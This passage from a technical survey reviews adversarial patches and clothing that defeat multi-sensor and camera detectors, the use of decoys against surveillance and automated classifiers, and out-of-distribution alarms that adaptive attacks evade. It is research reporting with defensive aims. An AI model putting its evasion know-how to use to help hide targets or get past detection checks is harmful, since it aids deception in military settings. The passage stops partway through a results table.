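The patch's location made a large difference. With a patch on the background, such as the road, one model's mAP fell from 0.82 to 0.35 and another's from 0.89 to 0.55, but the other four models' scores barely changed. With a patch on the target itself, which is the relevant case for a painted truck, all six models failed, and their average confidence in the target fell from 0.73 to 0.16. A camera-only model's confidence fell further, from 0.96 to 0.10, so the LiDAR data helped a little.

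Cheng and colleagues tested a printed patch physically, but only on the camera side. They photographed a real street scene with people and the patch, put the photographs into 30 frames of the dataset, and kept the original LiDAR data. Confidence in the pedestrians fell from 0.67 to 0.22. A real LiDAR would also have recorded the printed board, and the test does not show how that would have affected the result.

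### Finding the odd one out

The third row of the table is Yang and colleagues' own defense, which DARPA sponsored. A small extra network compares the features from all the sources and estimates which one, if any, disagrees with the rest. With *k* sources, the merged result is

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i\, e_i$$

For *i* from 1 to *k*, *o*<sub>i</sub> is the estimated probability that source *i* is under attack, and *e*<sub>i</sub> is a merger of all the other sources. The last term covers the case in which no source is under attack, so *e*<sub>k+1</sub> merges all of them. If the network estimates a 95% probability that the camera is under attack, the merger that leaves the camera out gets 95% of the weight in the result.

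The researchers attacked each source in turn and trained the network to identify which one was under attack. They left the large networks that process each sensor's data unchanged, so they trained only about 3.3% of the model's parameters. With the defense, average precision (AP) was 3 points lower on clean data and fell by at most 5.5 more under attack, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the defense.

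Comparing sources to find the one under attack works only if the sources overlap enough. On the driving data, the network correctly identified the attacked source 94 to 98% of the time. On kitchen videos, where the sources were pictures, motion and sound, it did so only 73 to 89% of the time, and it raised a false alarm on a third of the clean clips.

The sources also have to fail separately, an assumption that the driving test did not check. Two of its three inputs come from cameras, so a printed pattern would appear in both. If it corrupted both, the LiDAR might appear to be the faulty source. Yang and colleagues tested only digital attacks on one source at a time and left physical attacks and attacks on several sources to future work.

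A drone with two sensors can't use this method. If its daylight camera reports a bush and its thermal camera reports a truck, the disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to ignore.

### The camera-radar study of October 2026

More recent fusion models still have this problem. Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested five algorithms that combine a camera with radar in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026). Two, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects, and the other three estimate distances. Four use middle fusion and one uses late fusion. The researchers found no early-fusion model with public code.

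They simulated every attack on nuScenes data, one sensor at a time, and did not optimize any attack against a particular model. The eight camera attacks were three kinds of blur that imitate a dirty lens, four kinds of motion blur, and distortion from an extra lens. The three radar attacks gave radar points false distances, removed points, or added false ones. The table shows selected results at each attack's strongest setting. The numbers for Cam&mmWave, one of the distance models, are average errors, so lower is better.

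| Attack | RADIANT (mAP) | CRN (mAP) | Cam&mmWave (error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Camera tests: no attack* | 0.363 | 0.473 | 2.04 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.272 | 0.353 | 10.53 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.272 | 0.354 | 10.42 |
| Lens distortion | 0.270 | 0.366 | 7.74 |
| *Radar tests: no attack* | 0.380 | 0.575 | 2.04 |
| Distances wrong by 200% | 0.365 | 0.530 | 2.31 |
| 70% of points removed | 0.370 | 0.559 | 2.09 |
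| 50% more points, all false | 0.372 | 0.537 | 2.07 |

The detectors' starting scores differ between the two sets of tests, so each result should be compared with the unattacked row above it. The camera attacks in the table cut the detectors' mAP by 23 to 26%, and the radar attacks cut it by 2 to 8%. Vertical motion blur increased Cam&mmWave's error about fivefold, while the worst radar attack increased it by 13%. The other two distance models' errors were two to four times as large under vertical motion blur and at most 21% larger under any radar attack.

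Moderate attacks caused most of the drop in detection accuracy. At the weakest of three settings for vertical motion blur, RADIANT lost 20% of its mAP and CRN lost 14%. RADIANT's score levelled off at the middle setting, possibly because the researchers altered images from only the front camera, and the nuScenes cars carry six. If the score covers all six views, the loss in the attacked view was larger than the reported figure.

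Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference between the sensors to how the models use them. A camera image is detailed, whereas radar supplies only scattered points. The detectors typically propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal, which discards many false points. They also give less weight to radar points that look unreliable, and some models in effect fall back on the camera. The detectors have no comparable protection against a bad image. The distance models use radar measurements more directly, so radar attacks affect them somewhat more.

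A model may therefore resist radar attacks only because it makes little use of radar. CRN lost only 3% of its mAP when 70% of the radar points disappeared, which suggests that the radar added little to what the camera already provided. A sensor that adds so little can't take over when the camera fails.

The comparison also depends on the strength chosen for each type of corruption, because blurred images and missing radar points have no common scale. An attacker who optimized false radar points against a particular model might do much more damage, as Hallyburton and colleagues' second attack did with LiDAR.

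Zhou and colleagues suggest that future models should continuously estimate each sensor's reliability and give less weight to unreliable ones. When two sensors disagree, the software could predict the current scene from earlier frames and give more weight to the sensor that better matches the prediction. They have not built or tested this. A buyer can already run a simpler check by blanking out each sensor in turn and measuring what the system still detects. Testers could do the same on the multi-sensor vehicles in DARPA's SABER program.

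### One pattern for two cameras

Many military drones pair a daylight camera with an infrared one. Most patches computed to fool daylight cameras work poorly on infrared ones. In one test in *CDUPatch*, a patch computed without regard to infrared succeeded 41% of the time in daylight images and 21% in infrared ones. A single patch computed for both succeeded 69% and 74% of the time. Some of the paper's researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, so military interest in such patches already exists.

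Most of the evidence comes from stored images and simulation. On a public set of paired daylight and infrared drone images of vehicles, the white-box attacks in *CDUPatch* succeeded 58 to 70% of the time against four detectors that combine both image types, compared with 2 to 11% for random patches. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) report success rates of 64 to 82% against five detectors on the same dataset, and 36 to 63% when they built the patch on one detector and tried it on another. Their patch is meant to depend less than earlier infrared patterns on surface temperature, which changes with sunlight and wind. It succeeded 54 to 59% of the time in simulated scenes that included snow, desert and a city at night, but they did not try it on a real vehicle.

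*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (Zhu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports attack success rates of 57 to 66% on four datasets against COMO, a recent detector that combines daylight and infrared images. However, the attack combined a patch with edits to the infrared images that moved each target slightly away from its position in the daylight image. This shift simulates a timing difference between the two cameras, which an attacker can't cause by painting a truck. Without the shift, the patch succeeded 44% of the time on drone images, or 53% if it did not also have to look natural.

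Zhu and colleagues also recomputed the *CDUPatch* attack against COMO. It succeeded 55% of the time on drone images but only 24% on images of pedestrians at night, where the original researchers had reported 63 to 73% against other detectors. A competitor's version of an attack may be weaker than the original, but the gap suggests that results for one fused detector are a poor guide to results for another.

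Timing errors between sensors are a problem for defenders with or without a patch. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) reports that delaying the LiDAR data by a single frame cut one fused system's mAP by 88.5%. A drone that combines sensors therefore needs reliable clocks, and its software should check that the data from each sensor were recorded at the same moment.

The physical evidence for visible-infrared patches is much more limited. *CDUPatch* tested printed patches on the roofs of real cars, using drones that carried both kinds of camera. In the examples, the detectors missed the cars from several angles, at different distances and against different backgrounds, even when the patch was built using a different model. The patches worked only within a certain range of distances and angles. The results are mostly example images, so they show that one pattern can defeat both cameras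 outdoors but not how often it would.

Daylight and infrared cameras share a weakness because both record light or heat from a vehicle's surface, which the crew can change. Radar depends more on shape and material, so pairing a camera with radar probably makes hiding harder than pairing it with a second type of camera. Building a decoy that looks right to several sensors is a separate problem for the enemy. Even a third kind of sensor does not rule out an attack. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes a 2024 study in which researchers designed a single object to attack a driving system's camera, LiDAR and radar together.

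## Can sensing in several bands expose a good decoy?

A detector that labels a plywood howitzer "howitzer" is doing what its developers trained it to do, unlike one that misjudges a real truck because of a painted pattern. From far enough away, the copy looks like the real gun in a daylight image. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* reports that for some types of weapon in Ukraine, at least half are imitations. To tell a copy from a real gun, the defender needs a measurement that differs between plywood and steel.

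### What each sensor measures

The US Army's *Camouflage, Concealment, and Decoys* (1999), a field manual since replaced, describes the sensors that soldiers have to hide from. The table applies them to a decoy howitzer made of plain plywood with a good coat of paint.

| Sensor | What it measures | How the plywood gun differs |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight camera | Reflected light in a few broad colours | Hardly at all from a distance |
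| Thermal camera | Heat radiation from surfaces | No barrel warmed by firing |
| Radar | Echoes of its own radio waves | Weak echo, since wood reflects them poorly |
| Hyperspectral camera | Reflected light in many narrow bands | Perhaps a different surface material |
| Microphones | Sound and its time of arrival | Never fires |
| Radio receivers | Transmissions and their direction | No crew on the radio |

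The thermal camera needs some explanation. Every surface radiates energy, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount per square metre:

$$M = \varepsilon\,\sigma\,T^4$$

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *σ* is a constant, and *ε* is the emissivity, the fraction (0 to 1) of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits at the same temperature. With equal emissivity, an engine cover at 330 K (57 °C) radiates (330/290)⁴ ≈ 1.7 times as much as a panel at 290 K (17 °C). A vehicle that has just been driven therefore stands out from an unheated copy.

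But a hot surface with low emissivity can still look cold. *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the emissivity of metals as roughly 0.05 to 0.3. At 0.3, bare metal at 330 K radiates only about half as much as a perfect radiator at 290 K, and the camera also records heat that the metal reflects from its surroundings. In one of the paper's examples, the infrared detector missed a metal tank.

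Sensors in different bands respond to different properties, so a decoy maker has to match each property separately. Paint and a heater, for example, do not reproduce a vehicle's radar echo or radio traffic. The BBC reports that the Russian firm Rusbal makes flat decoys to mislead observers in the air or in space, others that imitate engine heat or soldiers' radio traffic, and radar reflectors. Some makers combine several signatures in one product. Kyiv Post describes inflatable vehicles with thermal and radar signatures supposedly close enough to fool even the most sophisticated enemy, though it cites no test.

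### What a second reading adds

Bayes' rule shows how much a sensor reading *r* should change the defender's estimate:

$$\frac{P(\text{real}\mid r)}{P(\text{decoy}\mid r)} = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{decoy})}\times\frac{P(r\mid\text{real})}{P(r\mid\text{decoy})}$$

The left side gives the odds after the reading. The right side multiplies the odds before the reading by how many times as often a real vehicle produces such a reading as a decoy does.

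Suppose an area contains one real vehicle for every four decoys, so the odds that a given object is real are 1 to 4. A thermal camera gives a "hot engine" reading for 90% of real vehicles and 10% of decoys, so this reading multiplies the odds by nine, making them 9 to 4. An independent radar reading of the same strength multiplies them by nine again, making them 81 to 4.

| Evidence | Odds, real to decoy | Chance that the object is real |
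|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 4 | 20% |
| One favourable reading | 9 : 4 | 69% |
| Two independent favourable readings | 81 : 4 | 95% |
| Two, but a quarter of the decoys match in both bands | 27 : 28 | 49% |
| Two, and every decoy matches in both bands | 1 : 4 | 20% |

In the last row, decoys produce the readings as often as real vehicles do, so the readings don't help tell them apart. The fourth row probably shows the more realistic danger, since an enemy needs only some good decoys to lower the correct estimate to about 50%. An operator who doesn't know about those decoys will still calculate 95%.

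As with any rule that both sensors must agree, insisting on two favourable readings would miss some real vehicles, here about four in 20.

### What trials have found

The most direct public test is in Bergman's 1996 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *The utility of hyperspectral data to detect and discriminate actual and decoy target vehicles*. It used images taken from an aircraft over Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in August 1995. The sensor recorded 210 narrow bands, from visible light into the infrared. Three real Humvees and two decoy Humvees stood in the open on grass.

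One of Bergman's two methods treats the 210 numbers for each pixel as an arrow and measures the angle between it and the arrow for a known object. Changes in brightness matter less with this method because they alter the arrow's length but not its direction. Neither method flagged a decoy when the reference was a real Humvee, or a Humvee when the reference was a decoy.

However, the Humvee references also matched other military vehicles, and one method matched them to camouflage nets. The average spectra of a Humvee and an M1 tank had a correlation of 0.91, which is within the range of 0.86 to 0.96 found between different spots on a single Humvee. Bergman concluded that the sensor was measuring the paint and not the vehicle. In this trial, spectra identified only the outer surface, although *Hyperspectral Imaging* (2025) describes them as "fingerprints" of materials and objects. A decoy with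 a more accurate surface might have passed as real.

The sample was also tiny, and one of the two decoys would not stay inflated, so Bergman called its data suspect. The reference spectra came from the same image as the test, whereas an army in the field would often have to use references recorded on another day in different light.

In 2026, Wang and colleagues at Fuzhou University in China tested a drone with three kinds of camera. One recorded 25 bands of red and near-infrared light, one heat, and one polarization, the direction in which light waves vibrate, which depends on a surface's material and roughness. The researchers used scale models of camouflaged vehicles and labelled them in five classes: metal tank, plastic tank, metal missile vehicle, plastic missile vehicle and jeep.

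Each camera had its own detector. The system accepted an object if at least two detectors gave it the same label in the same place, or if a single detector's confidence score was above 75%.

| Method | mAP | Share of vehicles found |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared alone | 0.731 | 52% |
| Spectral alone | 0.757 | 59% |
| Polarization alone | 0.772 | 62% |
| All images stacked in one network | 0.783 | 64% |
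| Vote among three detectors | 0.827 | 70% |

The vote helped because the detectors made different mistakes. For example, the spectral detector raised false alarms for plastic vehicles among trees, but the others could outvote it. However, these scores combine two tasks, finding a tiny object and telling metal from plastic. The researchers don't report how often the system mistook plastic for metal, the figure a commander would want. They also acknowledge a gap between scale models and real deployments. A model without a running engine can't show whether engine heat would make the distinction easier.

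### What has happened in war

During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircrews hunting Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers reported destroying about 80. The Gulf War Air Power Survey of 1993, quoted in Frontline's *SS-1 Scud*, could not confirm that they had destroyed any. Most, and perhaps all, of the objects they hit were decoys, other objects that resembled launchers, or vehicles such as tanker trucks with infrared and radar signatures "impossible to distinguish" from those of launchers.

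The tanker trucks were not built as decoys, but they are long metal vehicles with hot engines. Both kinds of sensor measured those features correctly, but neither could establish whether a truck carried a missile. The two readings are strong evidence that a target is not a plywood decoy, but they can be almost useless for telling a missile launcher from another truck.

Ukraine's air defenses now face a similar problem. About half of the drones in Russian attacks are imitations, a Ukrainian air force spokesman told the BBC, and on radar they look the same as armed Shahed drones. Even a known imitation isn't always safe to ignore. ABC News' *Operation False Target* describes one type that carries a live camera, which helps Russia locate the air defenses.

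A closer look has exposed some ground decoys without the need for a second band. A Ukrainian drone approached what seemed to be a group of Russian T-72 tanks and found inflatables with rounded corners and little detail, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys*. Other decoys have fooled drone crews. Wooden copies of HIMARS rocket launchers drew at least ten Russian Kalibr cruise missiles in 2022, a senior Ukrainian official said in a report cited by Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones*.

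Decoy makers have adapted as their enemies' checks improved. Workers at the Ukrainian company Metinvest (2023) said that Russian forces had started doing more reconnaissance before firing. The company then began imitating the heat of real weapons so that its decoys would also fool an observer with a thermal sight at night.

These accounts come largely from armies and manufacturers that have reasons to advertise success, and none reports how often added sensors exposed decoys. Most also describe people, not automated systems, judging whether a target is real. In *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), a veteran of the fighting in Ukraine who now runs a decoy company argues that deception should target automated classifiers as well as commanders, but states that the effect on classifiers is proposed, not observed.

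### Behaviour over time

A decoy can match a vehicle more easily for a moment than for a whole day. Ukrainska Pravda's *Destroy me quickly* (2024) reports that soldiers told a Ukrainian volunteer the main problem with some early decoys of an anti-tank missile system was that they didn't shoot.

*Без права на ошибку* (2026), an admiring article in the Russian state newspaper Российская газета, describes the signs one drone unit looks for to identify a real position. These are footpaths that form gradually, heat from a generator, glare from a tablet screen and the occasional drone launch. The unit strikes when all these signs indicate the same place, and it leaves the decoys it has identified for new recruits to practise on.

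Several signs together are hard to fake because they have to agree. A vehicle that has just moved should have fresh tracks and a warm engine that then cools. If an object's engine stays hot all night but the object never moves, an analyst has reason to doubt it. A thin plastic shell also warms and cools faster than a thick steel hull. Two thermal images taken some hours apart may therefore reveal more than a thermal and a daylight image taken at the same time.

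Crews can fake some of this. Ukrainian troops add wheel ruts, ammunition crates and toilets to their decoy positions, and one position fooled a visiting commander, an officer told the BBC. Kyiv Post describes inflatable vehicles that can move a little on radio-controlled tracks. But keeping up a convincing routine requires people and equipment for as long as the enemy is watching.

A cheaper trick is to put the decoy near a real weapon, whose fire can be mistaken for the decoy's. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade showed a dummy Russian launcher, of a type called Kozerog, in December 2026. Russian crews put such dummies in plain view near real weapons that are much better hidden. When the real weapon fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the source, and the first thing they find may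 be the dummy. The brigade also described a wrecked tank that Russian troops had disguised as the one that had fired, which was hidden nearby.

The more accurately a sensor locates the shot, the better it can defeat this trick. Listening posts can time the gap between a gun's flash and its sound. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a ten-second gap puts the gun about 3.4 kilometres away. Two posts can combine their distances to plot the gun's position. If that position is uncertain by 100 metres and the dummy stands 50 metres from the gun, the shot is about equally strong evidence for each, so applying Bayes' rule barely changes the odds between them.

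Evidence from behaviour also goes out of date. Ukrainian troops sometimes fire a real mortar, quickly remove it and leave a decoy in its place, according to the officer who spoke to the BBC. An analyst who correctly locates the shot and attributes it to the object now on the screen would be mistaking the decoy for the mortar.

An observer can sometimes provoke a reaction instead of waiting for one. In January 2025, Maurin made a fake radio call near Pokrovsk, pretending to be in a trench that might have been in Russian hands. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers and an unarmed third person coming out of a bunker to check the trench. Dummies would not have moved, but disciplined soldiers might not have either.

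### Range, weather, cost and time

Distance blurs the details that distinguish a decoy. At the low altitude of Bergman's trial, each pixel covered a square of ground about 0.8 metres wide. The same sensor could fly high enough for a pixel to be 3 metres wide and cover 9 square metres. A Humvee seen from above covers about 10 square metres, so at that height most of its pixels would mix vehicle with grass.

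Weather and darkness affect some bands more than others. Radar works through fog, mist and smoke, and thermal cameras cope with ordinary fog better than daylight cameras do, according to the Department of the Army. A hyperspectral camera that relies on reflected sunlight, like the one at Aberdeen, is of little use at night, when Iraq launched more than 80% of its Scuds. A defender who plans on two independent readings may therefore have only one at night or in bad weather.

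Good sensors are also scarce. The Department of the Army notes that sophisticated sensors are expensive and often have narrow fields of view, so an army will use them mainly where it already suspects a target. Hupel and Stütz (2022), in *Adopting Hyperspectral Anomaly Detection for Near Real-Time Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery*, say that small reconnaissance drones usually carry only basic sensors. The practical solution is to search with a cheap drone and check what it finds with a better-equipped one, but the check takes time.

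Computing time is becoming less of an obstacle. Wang and colleagues' system took 16 milliseconds per set of images on a computer aboard the drone. Moving a second sensor close enough may take much longer, and the target may leave first. In 1991, an American military analyst said that photo interpreters "can tell in two seconds if this stuff is fake", but the Los Angeles Times article *Foe Skilled at Trickery, Decoys Show* adds that pilots could be fooled, especially in cloud. Even a visible launch often gave pilots too little time. Strike aircraft crews saw 42 Scud launches but found the target well enough to attack it in only eight cases.

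## Can a system notice that its input is suspicious?

Telling a decoy from a real gun usually takes another measurement. Software can also check the existing image for warning signs, such as low confidence, odd values inside the neural network, a detection box that flickers between frames, or a patch of unusually busy texture. Most of these checks measure how unusual an input is, which is only loosely related to whether an enemy made it.

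### Scores and thresholds

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs unlike those in the model's training data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute a score for each image and flag any image whose score reaches a threshold.

The simplest score is the model's confidence in its best label. Another score uses the features, or internal numbers, that a network computes for each image. Features of images in the same class tend to form a cluster. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures how far a new image's features lie from the centre of the nearest cluster, allowing for how widely the training images spread in each direction.

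The energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), uses the raw scores that the network gives each class before it converts them into percentages. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) writes it as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{c} e^{f_c(x)/T}$$

Here *f*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is the raw score of image *x* for class *c*, and *T* is a constant, usually 1. Familiar images tend to get high raw scores and therefore low energy. Suppose a network with three classes gives one image raw scores of 10, 6 and 5, and gives another image scores of 3, −1 and −2. Its confidence is about 98% for both, because confidence depends only on the gaps between the scores. The energies are about −10 and −3, so an energy threshold can flag the second image without flagging the first, which a confidence threshold can't do.

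The defender then has to choose the threshold. In this invented example, energies follow a bell curve centered on −10 for familiar images and one centered on −5 for unfamiliar images, both with a standard deviation of 2.

| Flag images with energy above | False alarms (familiar images flagged) | Misses (unfamiliar images not flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| −7 | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| −6 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
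| −5 | 0.6% | 50.0% |

Researchers often summarize such a table with the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random familiar one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100, and guessing gives 50. The example's AUROC is about 96. Even with that high score, if a drone analyses 10,000 images and only 10 are unfamiliar, a threshold of −6 produces about 230 false alarms and 7 correct ones.

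No score is best in every case. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* compared several on a classifier of small everyday photographs, with each threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. On one set of unfamiliar images, energy missed 40%, confidence 59% and feature distance 69%. On another, feature distance missed only 15% and energy 53%. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) built harder tests for newer methods and also found that none consistently beat the others. A defender would need to know what the unfamiliar inputs will look like to pick the right score.

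### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better scores can't make a classifier reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to tell trucks from cars learns only the features that separate the two. If a dog shares some of those features with trucks, the network may confidently label it a truck. The researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Feature distance reached an AUROC of only 54, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped. A military network trained to separate tanks from trucks could likewise mislabel a combine harvester with confidence. A network can also be unsure about a familiar object, such as a half-hidden truck.

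The most relevant military test comes from US Navy and Air Force researchers. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simulated radar images of ten types of vehicle, with heavy noise added. They scored each image by the distance from its features to those of the nearest reference image, and set the threshold to flag 1% of the reference images. The table gives the range across four networks.

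| Test images | Flagged (%) | Flagged images classified correctly (%) | Other images classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, without the added noise | 48–92 | 92–98 | 83–100 |
| Real radar, similar viewing angle | 16–32 | 52–78 | 76–92 |
| Real radar, much steeper angle | 82–96 | 25–80 | 36–100 |
| Photographs of small objects | 100 | – | – |

The method flagged every photograph, but a radar system is unlikely to receive photographs. On real radar images from a similar angle, the flags carried some information, since the networks were less accurate on flagged images. But the most accurate network flagged 432 of 1,345 images, and rejecting them would have removed 336 right answers along with 96 wrong ones. At the steeper angle, the same network had both the most flags and the highest accuracy, though that test used only 114 images of two vehicle types. Rainey and colleagues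 conclude that OOD detection can't replace a measure of the model's performance.

A change of scene can disrupt a recognition system more than a new vehicle can. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in two simple scenes. It classified 96.8% of new images from those scenes correctly, but only 22.8% from more cluttered places. A network trained on the same simple scenes with the vehicles blacked out still scored 75.6% on them, so the ground held much of the information needed to identify the vehicle. If a network's features describe the ground as well as the vehicle, a detector based on distances between features will probably respond to fresh snow as readily as to a new type of tank.

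Shaya also found that networks rarely withhold a label when their training data has gaps. When most vehicle types had training images from the test angle but a few did not, the network correctly classified only 9.0% of the images of those few. It mislabeled most of the rest as types that did have training images from that angle. When no type had images from that angle, accuracy was 22.4%.

Other work on aerial and radar images also suggests caution. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RS-OOD*, say that existing methods are poorly suited to images from aircraft and satellites, because data are scarce and each scene mixes objects of very different sizes. According to *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024), developers of detectors for unknown radar targets generally tune the threshold on a few test samples, which an army won't have for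 a vehicle it has never seen. In *GEPC* (2026), images of open sea count as normal and images containing a ship count as abnormal, so an alarm indicates a target rather than an attempt to deceive the system.

### Attacks that look normal

A hostile input need not be unusual. An attacker who knows how the alarm score is computed can search for an image that fools the model while also minimizing that score, so that the alarm isn't triggered.

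*Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (2024) tested a detector based on entropy, which is high when a model spreads its confidence evenly over many classes. On small everyday photographs, the detector's AUROC was 0.90 without an attack. Faint changes to the unfamiliar images cut it to 0.14, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the detector usually rated the altered images as more normal than the familiar ones. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024), four detectors had an AUROC below 0.3 under a strong attack on a larger network.

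Training the alarm on attacks helps, as it does for object detectors. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) compared several alarms on handwritten digits. Under attack, the scores of four ordinary alarms fell from between 86 and 94 to 6 or less, while the two best robust alarms still scored 85 and 86. Digits are easy, however, and on everyday photographs *RODEO* (2025) reports that one of those two fell from 87 to 69 under attack.

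All these attacks change pixels directly, so they show only that the scores can be defeated in principle. The tests on video and clothing are better evidence of what an enemy could do in the field.

### Checks across video frames

A real truck doesn't vanish for half a second and come back, so software can compare frames and look for breaks. In simulated video in *AdvSerial* (2026), a physical attack made the old detector YOLOv2 lose pedestrians for a median of about 11 frames in a row (roughly 0.4 seconds at 30 frames a second) and a maximum of about 29 (roughly one second). Trackers that depended on the detector lost the pedestrian, but one that compared each frame with a stored picture of the target was largely unaffected.

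The attack failed against that tracker because it was designed for detectors. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used a computed pattern on an umbrella to attack person-following drones whose trackers use stored pictures. They then tested checks meant to expose such attacks. PercepGuard classifies an object by how its box moves and changes size over ten frames, and raises an alarm if the result isn't "pedestrian". VOGUES compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's and checks whether the person's pose changes naturally. The table shows how often each raised an alarm.

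| Situation | PercepGuard (%) | VOGUES (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tracking | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary umbrella | – | 66.3 |
| Attack that ignores the check | 60.7 | 88.8 |
| Adaptive attack | 2.8 | 52.4 |

PercepGuard almost never raised an alarm during the adaptive attack. VOGUES raised one about half the time, but a harmless umbrella set it off more often than the attack did. A defender who raised the alarm threshold to tolerate umbrellas would probably miss the attack as well. The researchers had to adapt VOGUES to a different kind of tracking and rebuild part of it, so the original might perform better.

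A third check, VisionGuard, compares the drone's movement with a prediction. It missed the attack at every threshold tested, including some that produced alarms in normal flight. The test used only one attacked sequence and one normal one.

### Nine defenses and one set of clothes

Tools such as Segment and Complete (SAC) search an image for patches and erase them, which is a narrower task than detecting unusual images in general. Unlike certified masking, they work only if the patch looks different from its surroundings or causes unusual activity inside the network.

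In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues at Tsinghua University published the broadest physical test of such tools. They first tested how patch size affects Feature Norm Clip (FNC), which caps unusually large values inside the network. With patches of the usual size, the detector's average precision (AP) for people was at least 53 out of 100 with FNC, even under an adaptive attack, and 37 without FNC. When the patches were one and a half times as wide, FNC gave no significant benefit against the adaptive attack. Against patches computed without regard to FNC, AP with FNC stayed above 60 at every size, so testing only those patches would not have revealed the problem.

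Because clothes cover more of a person than any patch, the researchers computed patterns for a shirt and trousers. They tested nine defenses against these patterns on the detector Faster R-CNN, first with rendered people and then with printed clothes. Among the defenses not yet described, IDBD and Jedi look for regions where the pixels vary irregularly, APE looks for abnormal values inside the network, and UDF adds a computed frame around the image. The adversarially trained detector had learned from faint noise rather than patches.

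| Defense | AP, random pattern (rendered) | AP, computed pattern (rendered) | ASR, one printed set (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.52 | 0.03 | 96.09 |
| Adversarial training | 93.72 | 5.97 | 64.84 |
| FNC | 89.05 | 0.91 | 98.44 |
| LGS | 89.21 | 0.87 | 82.81 |
| IDBD | 88.31 | 1.72 | 69.53 |
| SAC | 48.46 | 0.43 | 96.09 |
| APE | 88.31 | 0.05 | 94.53 |
| UDF | 73.25 | 1.51 | 81.25 |
| Jedi | 88.65 | 5.32 | 87.50 |
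| NAPGuard | 87.35 | 0.08 | 96.09 |

In the rendered tests, only adversarial training and FNC faced patterns computed against them. The other seven defenses failed against a pattern computed for the undefended detector. Results for a second detector, FCOS, were similar, and no defense scored above 6.74.

For the physical test, two people wore the printed clothes and turned in circles about four metres from a camera. The researchers sampled evenly spaced frames from the videos to cover every side of the body. An attack succeeded if the detector drew no box that both had a confidence above 0.5 and matched the person's true position closely enough. The paper's abstract gives the attack success rate on the undefended detector as 96.06%, while its results table gives 96.09%, which fits 123 of 128 frames. If there were 128 frames, the best defense failed in 83 of them.

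The researchers designed the pattern on these clothes against three models at once: the undefended detector, the adversarially trained one and the one with FNC. It beat seven other defenses not used in its design, so keeping the choice of defense secret would have helped little.

SAC and NAPGuard had the same failure rates as the undefended detector on all four sets of printed adversarial clothes in the study, so they apparently removed nothing that affected detection. But in the rendered tests, SAC erased clothes with a harmless random pattern, which cut AP from 89 to 48.

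How well adversarial training works depends heavily on what the attacker knows. Clothes designed to fool the undefended detector hid their wearers from the adversarially trained detector only 5% of the time, but clothes designed to fool the trained detector hid them from it 77% of the time.

Most defenses did best when the wearer stood side-on, because less of the pattern was visible. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defense. The attack worked less often at greater distances against most defenses, but its success rate stayed above 20% at every distance tested. The test used only two people and one camera. The results are still strong evidence against these defenses at close range, but they are weak evidence about drones, because a drone looking down from 60 metres would see much less of the pattern.

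### Success on unseen patches

Researchers report better results for some newer defenses. In *The Unseen Adversaries*, Kumar and Agarwal (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell images with a patch from images without one. The best classifier was about 99% accurate when the same patch appeared in training and testing. When they trained on one patch and tested on nine others, the best average accuracy fell to 80% on one set of photographs and 77% on another. Adding noise to the images lowered it by about another 5 or 6 points.

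These patches were new to the patch detector, but none were designed to evade it. Kumar and Agarwal used ten ready-made patches that other researchers had computed against three older image classifiers. The patches were also weak against object detectors, lowering the mAP of Faster R-CNN only from 37 to 34. The 80% accuracy against them is therefore probably the best case.

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) did use adaptive attacks in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. This team, also at Tsinghua, includes three of the researchers from the clothing study. Their filter separates an image into fine and coarse detail, marks regions where the detail is unusually strong, and blurs them. An adversarially trained detector then processes the filtered image. The table shows AP for people. The team computed every attack against the complete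 defense.

| Defense | No attack | Patch on a board | Patch on a T-shirt | Patterned clothes | Camouflage clothes |
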